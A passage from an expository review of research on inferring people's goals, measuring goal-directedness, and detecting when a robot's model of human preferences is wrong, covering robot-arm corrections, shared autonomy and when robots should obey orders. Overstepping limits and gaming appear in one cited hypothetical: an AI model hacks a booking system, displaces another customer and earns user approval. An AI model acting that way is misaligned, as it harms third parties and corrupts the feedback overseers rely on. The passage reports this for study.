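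A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. For the same reason, the five moves that were poor for goal A would score about 0.29 each with respect to A, out of a possible 1.39. Anyone using MEG to test whether A fits would need to make the score negative when a system does worse than random, an adjustment that MacDermott and colleagues mention but don't adopt.

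One test of the measure used a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without letting the wind blow it over a cliff. As the agent's rate of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best utility function that a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9. A second test made the task easier by widening the target, and scored the best policy for each width. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed, and the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

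The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 throughout the second test. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, even though any target square would have satisfied it.

Unlike the posterior in *Agents and Devices*, MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in absolute terms. But it has no device hypothesis, and a simple reactive rule can be just as far from random as the pursuit of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the policy's own actions. The triangle running in circles would then seem to have the goal of making exactly those moves. To avoid this, they define utility over other variables, such as positions in the grid, so the result depends on which variables the researcher chooses. If the system's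 goal depends on a variable the researcher left out, its score may be misleadingly low.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy's goal-directedness as a ratio. In one version, the numerator is the probability of getting the policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward function, and the denominator is the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio. In small random worlds, the classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy stayed where it was, which optimised policies did less often. As in *Agents and Devices*, the classifier chooses between only two possible origins for a policy, and their probabilities add up to 1.

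### Whether the answer depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin by removing the cheese from the mouse's maze, so that every route is equally good and MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so it doesn't rule out that the mouse is looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already allowed for this, since they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

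The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. All three goals lead to the same moves in the maze, so no score based on those moves can tell them apart. An entry on a recogniser's list may likewise cover several goals that call for different actions only later, perhaps after the system has started to help.

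Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing. The calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, and recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, had already accepted this sort of relativity without treating it as a defect. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which an observer can describe as having the goal of setting it to 20°C. A reward function that is zero everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and this principle is part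 of what Abel and colleagues call a reference frame. They suggest predictive power as one possible principle but leave the choice open. Their argument is philosophical and they do not offer a formal proof.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report a similar mathematical result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Within their framework, every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. They regard mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. On this view, the triangle following the walls can be both an agent and a device, and its posterior of 1.00 is a comparison of how useful the two descriptions are.

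Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if goal-directedness is elusive in theory, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear. The reply suits a system that infers goals. Designers choose which goals to list, but whether goal A predicts a person's next move better than random choice does is a factual question. The system can check this without settling whether the person "really" has goal A.

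Other researchers think that behaviour alone is not enough. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to infer agency only from behaviour, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated a grid toward a goal square. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from that activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. An observer who saw only the moves might have taken these moves for failures to pursue the goal, when the model may have been pursuing it with a faulty map.

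The evidence for this is incomplete, because Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. The reconstructed map may not be what guides the model. In a separate test, they put a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Their map-reading classifier could not have detected this attraction, because "key" was not among the five labels it could give a square.

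## Robot arms that test whether any known goal fits

MacDermott and colleagues fitted β to a system's behaviour to score how goal-directed it was. Roboticists at the University of California, Berkeley, had already fitted β to people's behaviour to decide how much a robot should trust its inferences about what those people wanted.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup next to a person, who pushes the arm away because she thinks it is too close to her body. The robot's cost function includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to change the cup's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

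The robot judges a path by its features, which are measurable quantities such as the height of the cup or the speed of the arm. Its cost for a path is a weighted sum of these features, so a goal is a set of weights. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path that the person wants. Earlier robots then changed their weights by a simple rule:

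new weights = old weights − step size × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Under this rule, the robot learns from every push that changes one of its features, whatever the reason for the push. But no set of weights can represent "stay away from me".

### Inferring β along with the goal

The noisily rational model needs a value for β, and designers usually fix one in advance. Bobu and colleagues treated it as another unknown. The robot holds a joint belief about the weights and β, and updates both by Bayes' rule:

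P(weights, β | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | weights, β) × P(weights, β)

This changes the result of the five-move example, in which goal A reached 99% although every move was poor for it. If the best move is worth one unit more than the others under either goal, the predictions for A and B differ only in β, which is about 1.95 for A and 3.09 for B. Suppose the system instead allows both of these values and a β of 0 for each goal, with the same prior for all six combinations. After the five moves, A and B are at 50% each, and 99% of the probability is on a β of 0. A's lead came entirely from the assumption that a person with goal B would make fewer mistakes than one with goal A.

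A low β ordinarily means that someone is behaving erratically. But a person who seems erratic under every goal on the list may instead be sensibly pursuing a goal that the list lacks. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses β to measure "situational confidence", or how well the robot's hypotheses can explain what the person is doing. The idea came from earlier research on predicting where pedestrians will walk.

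The calculation also gives the robot a default, which is to ignore behaviour it can't explain. When β is 0, every set of weights gives the behaviour the same probability, so the behaviour is no evidence for any of them and the robot's belief returns to its prior.

Bobu and colleagues make β meaningful in two ways. They fix the overall size of the weights, because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. They also don't let β go below 0, so behaviour that runs against a goal counts as a bad fit, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a high score.

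A β of 0 is equivalent to the random-choice catch-all, so its likelihood also depends on what else the person could have done. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so Bobu and colleagues approximated them with a sample of 1,500, each the best path for some randomly chosen set of weights. For this robot, "random" behaviour therefore means choosing among 1,500 purposeful paths. The researchers concede that they can't justify this sampling theoretically, but report that it works well in practice.

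### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

In the 2020 work, Bobu and colleagues tested the joint belief on 12 people. Each person guided a real robot arm by hand, moving the cup of coffee it held from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

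| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No preference among the weights, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, but from a different starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for some demonstrations |
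| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The first two results are what the method is meant to produce. When people started from a different position, however, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot wrongly explained them well as "avoid the laptop". Other people took a short route that ignored the laptop, and β was low for paths of that kind. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, although "avoid the laptop" was slightly ahead of the alternatives.

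The attempts to stay close to the table show the opposite error. Because the robot adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, the ideal demonstration lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks natural to a human but is inefficient by the robot's measure, so their demonstrations seemed hard to explain even though their goal was on the list. Both errors became less serious with more demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues judged all four results by inspecting the robot's beliefs, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate.

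### Measuring confidence from a push

A robot can analyse demonstrations afterwards, but it has to respond to a push while the person is still pushing. Calculating the joint belief is too slow for that, so Bobu and colleagues assumed that the person first decides how the features should change and then changes them with as little effort as possible. If a much gentler push would have changed the features just as much, the person was probably trying to do something else.

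The 2018 version estimates β as:

β = k ÷ [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features, ‖u‖² is the square of the push's strength, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. The formula gives the value of β that makes the observed push most probable. A high β makes wasted effort improbable but also concentrates the prediction around the gentlest push, and the estimate balances these two effects. The 2020 version also multiplies the difference by a constant that represents how much people dislike effort.

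In a simplified example, people can push an arm only downwards or sideways, and the robot's only feature is height. One person pushes with a strength of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, giving a squared strength of 10. A purely downward push with a squared strength of 9 would have had the same effect on height, so β is 2 ÷ (2 × (10 − 9)), or 1. Another person pushes with a strength of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. The squared strength is still 10, but a downward push with a squared strength of 1 would have had the same effect on height, so β is 2 ÷ (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. The second person probably didn't care about height.

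To find out which values of β should count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from another 12 people. They asked each person to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They then calculated β as if the robot had only some of these features, so they knew whether it could represent the reason for each push. β was significantly higher when it could, and close to 0 when it couldn't. Pushes made for reasons the robot couldn't represent still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot using the old rule would have learned the wrong things from them.

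Bobu and colleagues used these recordings to fit one distribution of β for explained pushes and another for unexplained ones, where the person's reason is missing from the list. They used the second distribution as part of the catch-all's likelihood, which is a practical answer to Barnard's question about what probability "something else" gives to the data. This answer may not carry over to every missing reason, because the recordings cover only three kinds of correction. The later user study tested two of the same three, height and angle, so it doesn't show how well the calibration works for an unfamiliar one.

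The robot then combines β with the observed change in its features to get w, the probability that it can explain the push, and uses w to shrink the update:

new weights = old weights − step size × w × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

If w is 1, the robot follows the old rule. If w is 0.1, it makes a tenth of the change, and if w is 0, it learns nothing. Calculating w also requires an assumption about how unexplained pushes change the features. Bobu and colleagues model these changes as random scatter around the planned path and set the amount of scatter by hand. If they set it far too high or far too low, w is always 1 and the robot never detects an unexplained push.

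### The user study on corrections

Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected a real arm as it learned. Each person used both the old rule and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

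Before each task, participants watched the faulty path and the path they should teach, so that everyone had the same goal. They had one practice round and two recorded rounds with each method. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, they also had to correct any unwanted changes it made to the rest of its path.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret: how far the features of the arm's path were from those of the desired path | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) |
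| How far the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less movement with the new rule (p = 0.0025) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Participants' answers did not differ significantly between the methods on whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

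The survey results make sense because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, however well it measures its own confidence. The new rule only stops the robot from learning something false about height. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a small disadvantage of the rule for listed features.

Ignoring an unexplained push is a questionable default. The arm gives way while the person is pushing but then continues with its old aim, so someone worried about her own safety might have to push it repeatedly. Bobu and colleagues suggest this default for assistive robots that receive occasional corrections. For robots that move an object together with a person, they suggest that if β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot should stop and ask. Both responses use the same test of fit, and the designer has to decide which one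 is safer.

### Giving control back to the person steering

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the same test to shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps by inferring the goal. They used a common method called policy blending, which mixes the person's command with the robot's own choice of action:

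movement = h × person's command + (1 − h) × robot's best action for the most likely goal

The person's share of control, h, runs from 0 to 1. Some systems reduce it as the arm approaches the predicted goal, and others reduce it as the probability of that goal rises. Zurek and colleagues based it on β, which they estimate separately for each goal:

β for a goal = t × k ÷ [2 × (λ + extra cost)]

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of an action, and λ is a constant that comes from the prior on β. To find the extra cost, the robot adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish, then subtracts the cost of the best complete path from the start. This difference is how much worse the person's route is than the best route to that goal. Multiplying by t allows for small steering errors that add up over time.

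The person's share is then:

h = 1 ÷ β, or 1 if β is less than 1

Suppose an arm with seven joints has moved for ten steps, and λ is small enough to ignore. If the extra cost for the most likely goal is 7, β is 70 ÷ 14, or 5, so the person has 20% of the control and the robot has 80%. If the extra cost is 35 or more, β is at most 1 and the person has full control. The robot can make this decision without knowing what the person wants.

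The robot uses a separate threshold to decide when to learn. If β is below it for every goal on the list, the robot concludes that the person's goal is missing and asks for demonstrations. It uses them to learn a new cost function, which it adds to the list so that it can help next time.

To compare rules for sharing control, Zurek and colleagues steered a simulated arm along an ideal path to a goal that wasn't one of the two on its list. One of the listed goals fit the path better, and its probability quickly rose to 1, so a robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken full control from the person. Confidence in both goals stayed low throughout, so the person would have kept full control under Zurek and colleagues' rule. The same thing happened with goal A in the five-move example. The comparison used a single path, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't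 show how often the two measures conflict.

### The study with 11 people

Zurek and colleagues tested their confidence-based method on a simulated robot arm because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Eleven people used a keyboard to move the arm to a listed goal, move it to an unlisted goal, and pour out a cup at an unlisted place. They tried each task with no assistance, with ordinary policy blending, and with the confidence-based method. Ordinary policy blending gave the robot more control as the arm approached the predicted goal.

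When the goal was listed, the confidence-based method performed about as well as ordinary blending, so checking for missing goals did little harm to performance. The method took fewer key presses than unassisted steering (p < 0.0001) and kept the arm closer to the intended path (p = 0.0013).

On the two unlisted tasks, before the robot had learned anything new, participants using the confidence-based method needed fewer key presses than with ordinary blending (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). The method was practically indistinguishable from no assistance, as expected if the robot returns full control, so its advantage over blending came from not interfering.

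The confidence-based method showed no gain in several comparisons. The third measure, efficiency cost, adds up the squared speeds along the path, so smoother movement gets a lower, better score. Zurek and colleagues found no difference between the methods on this measure across the two unlisted tasks combined. In the pouring task, ordinary blending had the lowest score because the robot carried the arm smoothly to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring. The confidence-based method did beat ordinary blending when they analysed the simple unlisted goal separately (p = 0.0032).

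Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task, and the robot learned new cost functions from them. For the simple goal, the learned cost function reduced key presses compared with unassisted steering, but it didn't make the movement smoother or more accurate. For pouring, which was more complicated, it reduced both effort (p < 0.0001) and the efficiency cost (p = 0.0054).

Participants also rated whether the robot understood the task, reduced their effort and gave useful help. Before the robot had learned the unlisted tasks, every method scored poorly on all three, including the method that returned control to the user. Ratings improved only after the robot had learned those tasks. Returning control is a safe default when someone is already steering the arm, but people who expected help did not find it helpful.

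### Helping with all listed goals at once

A robot that uses policy blending helps with only one goal at a time. If several goals are plausible, it may have to wait until the person has almost finished. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested such a system with people using a robot arm to pick up pieces of food. On average, the system took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time.

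Their alternative, hindsight optimisation, looks for an action that is useful for many goals. For each action, the robot works out the expected cost of reaching each listed goal if it takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. It then averages these costs according to the goals' probabilities:

expected cost of an action = sum over listed goals of P(goal) × cost of taking the action and then reaching that goal

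If two cups are in front of the robot's hand, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the robot can move forward without identifying which cup the person wants. If the hand is exactly between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot waits.

The name comes from an approximation that makes the sum easy to calculate. The robot plans as though it will learn the true goal at the next moment, so it never acts just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared autonomy because the person's steering constantly provides information anyway.

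In their first study, ten people used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with policy blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though this preference for blending was not statistically significant. One person who had become faster with hindsight optimisation commented, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the more difficult feeding task, users preferred hindsight optimisation.

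Hindsight optimisation deals well with uncertainty about which listed goal is correct, but it assigns probabilities only to goals on the list. After the five moves that fit neither A nor B, the robot would help with A. If the probabilities were equal, it would make whatever movement was best for the listed goals on average, which might take the arm away from an unlisted goal. Zurek and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the methods that interfere when a person wants something new.

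Bobu and colleagues suggest planning for the average cost under the joint belief about weights and β. The robot would then average over the listed goals when they fit and return to its prior when they don't. But that prior is still a belief about the listed goals, so the robot would also need a rule for returning control to the person.

Javdani and colleagues also noticed that a robot helping to move an arm can become more confident in a goal simply because it has been moving toward it. This can happen if the robot infers the person's goal from the arm's movement, which includes its own contribution. To prevent this, they infer the goal only from the person's joystick commands. Zurek and colleagues score a reaching goal from the arm's positions, which include the robot's contribution. Their robot contributes nothing while β is 1 or less, so this feedback loop can't begin during a clear mismatch.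 It could begin if an unlisted goal were close enough to a listed one for β to rise above 1.

### When the fit is misleading

The false confidence about the laptop illustrates what Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A robot can lack the person's real goal and still explain the behaviour well with the features it has. Even with only three features, one happened to match what people were doing for another reason. Such coincidences become more common with more features. A large neural network that can represent almost any cost function could probably find one that makes any single path look efficient.

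A richer hypothesis space is more likely to contain the person's goal, but if the goal is missing, the robot is less likely to detect this from a poor fit. Bobu and colleagues address this by collecting many different demonstrations, since a wrong cost function that explains one path will eventually fail on others. This is possible when a robot learns offline from a set of recordings, but harder when someone corrects it once or twice while it is setting a table.

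Zurek and colleagues warn that someone who steers very erratically toward a listed goal could appear to have a new one. The robot would then stop helping a person who particularly needs it, and might ask for demonstrations of a task it can already do. This risk is especially relevant to assistive arms, whose users may have limited control over their movements, but Zurek and colleagues recruited their participants from a university campus, and most had technical backgrounds. The researchers' estimate tolerated some bad steering, but they didn't measure how much.

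As with Ramírez and Geffner's wandering agent, a poor fit doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a faulty model of how people behave. For example, the people who lowered the cup gradually may have wanted to stay close to the table and done it in a way the model didn't predict, or they may also have wanted a smooth movement, which the robot couldn't represent as those people understood it. Giving back control may be reasonable in either case, but learning a new goal is the right response only if a goal is missing.

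The model of human behaviour can also be wrong without lowering β. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead. In a grid with one reward at the bottom and a larger one at the top, she goes to the bottom because she can't see the top. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward must be nearly as large as the top one, or larger. That conclusion fits her path well, so a test of fit would not reject it. In experiments with random decision problems and a simulated car, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference. The harm was far greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality when the observer knew which kind to expect.

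Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case only a perfect model of human behaviour is enough, because even a very small bias in behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. A bias that small might barely affect how well the model fits, so a good fit alone can't guarantee a good inference. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model gives a better guarantee.

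Anca Dragan, who worked on both robot-arm projects and later joined Google DeepMind, returned to the problem in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). She recalled worrying, about a decade earlier, that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't know to leave a house of cards standing. Language models now have such knowledge, she said, but developers have no reliable way to turn it into the goal they train a model to pursue. Instead, they usually train a reward model on human feedback, which may not reflect what people want.

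Dragan recommended keeping a full probability distribution over reward functions rather than just the single best guess. This helps with accidental correlations. If people have approved of answers that contained a few emojis, the system can remain uncertain whether they liked the emojis or something else about the answers. The system should be equally cautious about the path that avoided both the laptop and the person's body, but a distribution can preserve both explanations only if the hypothesis space includes them.

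She said uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of systematic errors in the feedback: "If your feedback is systematically biased you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways". In one of her hypothetical examples, a user asks an AI model to reserve a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's reservation with the user's. The user sees the reservation, doesn't know how the model got it, and gives a thumbs up. A reward function that assigns high reward to having a reservation, however it was obtained, explains this approval perfectly, so β would be high.

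## A robot that goes back to following orders when its model fails

A robot has to work out what a push means, but when it gets an explicit order it has a simpler default, which is to obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot that infers people's preferences should follow an order and when it should overrule one. They point out that a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

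### The supervision game

In each round of the game, a human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot takes that action or a different one. As with the robot arms, an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The human and the robot both want a high reward, but only the human knows the weights. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. Each round has new actions that don't depend on earlier choices, so the robot never has to give up reward now to get more later.

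Milli and colleagues measure two things:

obedience = P(robot's action = human's order)

autonomy advantage = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot must sometimes disobey to do better than it would by following the human's orders.

A robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. The human's mistakes vary from round to round while the weights stay the same, so the robot can learn the weights by combining many orders. Suppose the human orders the best action 70% of the time. Once the robot knows the weights, it takes the best action every time, which means following 70% of the orders and overruling the rest. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on the average of its posterior over the weights never does worse, on average, than an obedient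 one. It does equally well only if it always obeys, and always obeying is the best policy only when the human never errs. When the human makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn but eventually gains more.

### What happens when a feature is missing

In each round of the simulations, the robot had ten possible actions, each with ten features. Milli and colleagues drew the weights and the features from normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The simulated human had a β of 0.5 under the convention most researchers use, which multiplies by β. Milli and colleagues divide by β, so they write the value as 2. The robot used maximum-likelihood estimation, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable, without using a prior.

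They then gave the robot the wrong number of features. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage stayed positive and still rose to the maximum. It disobeyed too often when features were missing, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, which means the human would have been better off with a robot that always followed orders.

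In the extreme case where the robot's model includes only one feature, the best action is the one with the most or the least of that feature, depending on the sign of its weight. No weight makes any of the other eight actions best. Milli and colleagues call an order for such an action dominated, and a robot that acts on its own estimate will never follow one. The human may have excellent reasons for the order, but the robot will treat it as a mistake because those reasons involve features missing from its model.

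Bobu and colleagues' robot arms learn less from human behaviour that they can't explain. Milli and colleagues' robot instead treats such behaviour as human error and overrules the person.

### The obedience check

Milli and colleagues' safeguard tests the robot's model before allowing it to disobey:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot follows every order.
2. For each of these orders, it finds the weights that make that one order most probable, ignoring all the others. It then checks whether a robot with those weights would have chosen the ordered action.
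3. It calculates the share of orders that pass this check.
4. If the share is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses, the robot goes on following orders indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimate from all the orders so far.

The second step needs a limit on the size of the weights. If an order is best under some set of weights, doubling the weights makes the order even more probable, so without a limit there is no most probable set.

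With an initial period of ten orders, the robot that used the check had a higher autonomy advantage than the unguarded robot when features were missing, and did equally well when none were missing. Milli and colleagues tested the robot with the check only on simulated humans who fit the noisily rational model exactly.

Ten orders are a small sample. If ε is less than 0.1, a single failure makes the robot obey permanently. Even so, a robot whose features could explain only 80% of orders would pass all ten about 11% of the time and then begin to disobey.

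### Why the check needs maximum likelihood

The check relies on a proof by Milli and colleagues that a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features always follows the first order it receives, unless that order is dominated. If dominated orders are expected to be rare, a low pass rate suggests that the robot's features are wrong.

A robot that uses a prior gives no such clear signal. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that its owner prefers tea, and the owner orders coffee. If people order the drink they prefer 70% of the time, the robot is still 89% sure that the owner prefers tea, so it brings tea. Its model could be correct, so the disobedience isn't evidence of a missing feature. Milli and colleagues write that it is unclear what simple property could replace the first-order test for a robot that would be optimal if its model were correct.

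A second advantage of maximum likelihood is that a wrong β never changes what the robot does. If the robot assumes twice the true β, it infers weights half as large and still ranks the actions in the same order. If the robot has a prior, a wrong β may change its actions. But because the weights rescale to offset β under maximum likelihood, β can't measure confidence the way it does for Bobu and colleagues' robot arms, whose weights have a fixed overall size.

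Ignoring the prior discards useful knowledge, but a strong prior can make a robot impossible to correct even when the true goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational human would always do this for the first shape, and half the time for the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior is:

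P(first shape | block at the side) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With a prior of 30% for the first shape, its posterior is only 46%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, with the same result. Whenever the prior for the wrong shape is above two thirds, the human cannot prevent this. A maximum-likelihood robot would have chosen correctly, because a block at the side is twice as probable under the first shape.

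Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a different remedy, which keeps the prior but has the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could avoid confusion by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. They prove that one move is enough to identify the goal if the human is perfectly rational and every goal has its own signal that the human can give without any loss. The remedy doesn't help someone who wants a third shape.

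### A richer model or a fallback to obedience

Milli and colleagues concluded from the simulations that designers should err toward too many features. If the true features are among them, the robot eventually learns to ignore the rest, and until then it is more obedient. This outcome is better than the fallback's, because a robot that only follows orders never improves on them.

However, adding features also weakens the check. With one feature, only two of ten actions can be best. With more features, more actions can be best for some set of weights, and with nine features in general position, all ten can. Every order then passes, whatever the human's reason. The check therefore can't detect that a robot in Milli and colleagues' setting is missing one of the ten true features. The loss may be small there, since each feature accounts on average for a tenth of the variation in reward. It could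 be larger in a kitchen, where the missing feature might be how close a knife is to someone's hand.

So a designer who adds features can't rely on the check to reveal whether any are still missing. A stricter test would use the weights learned from earlier orders to predict later orders, because weights that fit ten orders by coincidence should predict the next ten badly. This test requires more orders, and the robot would have to keep obeying while it collected them.

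Obedience also has drawbacks as a default. It requires someone present who can say what to do at every step, and the robot repeats all that person's mistakes. In the supervision game, the human knows the reward of every action. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) instead gives the human and the assistant different information, and the assistant may have to override an instruction to prevent harm. Refusing can also fail. In what Hornig calls a safety trap, the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the human wanted. Failing the obedience check shows only that the robot's model of preferences is poor. The robot may still know that the road ahead is icy, so a designer might want to still let it refuse orders on a few narrow grounds.

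### Options the person never had

A robot can have the right features and still learn the wrong weights if it is mistaken about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

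The error arises because a robot using the noisily rational model compares a choice with the options it thinks were available. Suppose someone who likes flashy packaging would choose the flashy packet 90% of the time, and someone who wants good value would choose it 10% of the time. With equal priors, the robot becomes 90% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. But if the shopper saw only that packet, either kind of shopper would have bought it, and the probability should have stayed at 50%. A test of fit wouldn't reveal the error, because the robot's favoured explanation gave the purchase a 90% probability.

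Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with some squares covered in lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and the robot inferred the reward while assuming the human had chosen from a different set. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the human's real options, so it is negative when the error happened to help.

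| Error in the robot's assumed set of options | Could the human choose the best option? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Adds options the human lacks | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Adds options the human lacks | No | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | No clear direction | 2.059 |

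The median regret was 0 in every row, so most of these errors did no harm. The last row has a high mean because of a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the human has only bad options and picks the least bad, but the robot's assumed set of options contains nothing worse. In one example, the human's path was the longest in the robot's set and crossed the most lava. The robot concluded that the human wanted long paths through lava, when the human wanted short paths that avoided it.

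Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes these disasters less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because its set was too large. In another of their simulations, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the human had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and that one extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

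Freedman and colleagues say that the robot should return to a safe baseline policy if a person does something the robot assumed was impossible. This fallback is similar to Milli and colleagues', and its trigger is easy to recognise. The more actions the robot assumes are possible, the less often the fallback is triggered, much as extra features make the obedience check easier to pass.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

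Each round of the supervision game is independent of the others. Most real tasks take many steps, so the robot must also make assumptions about how people plan. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, as in the supervision game. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examined how much a slightly wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward function.

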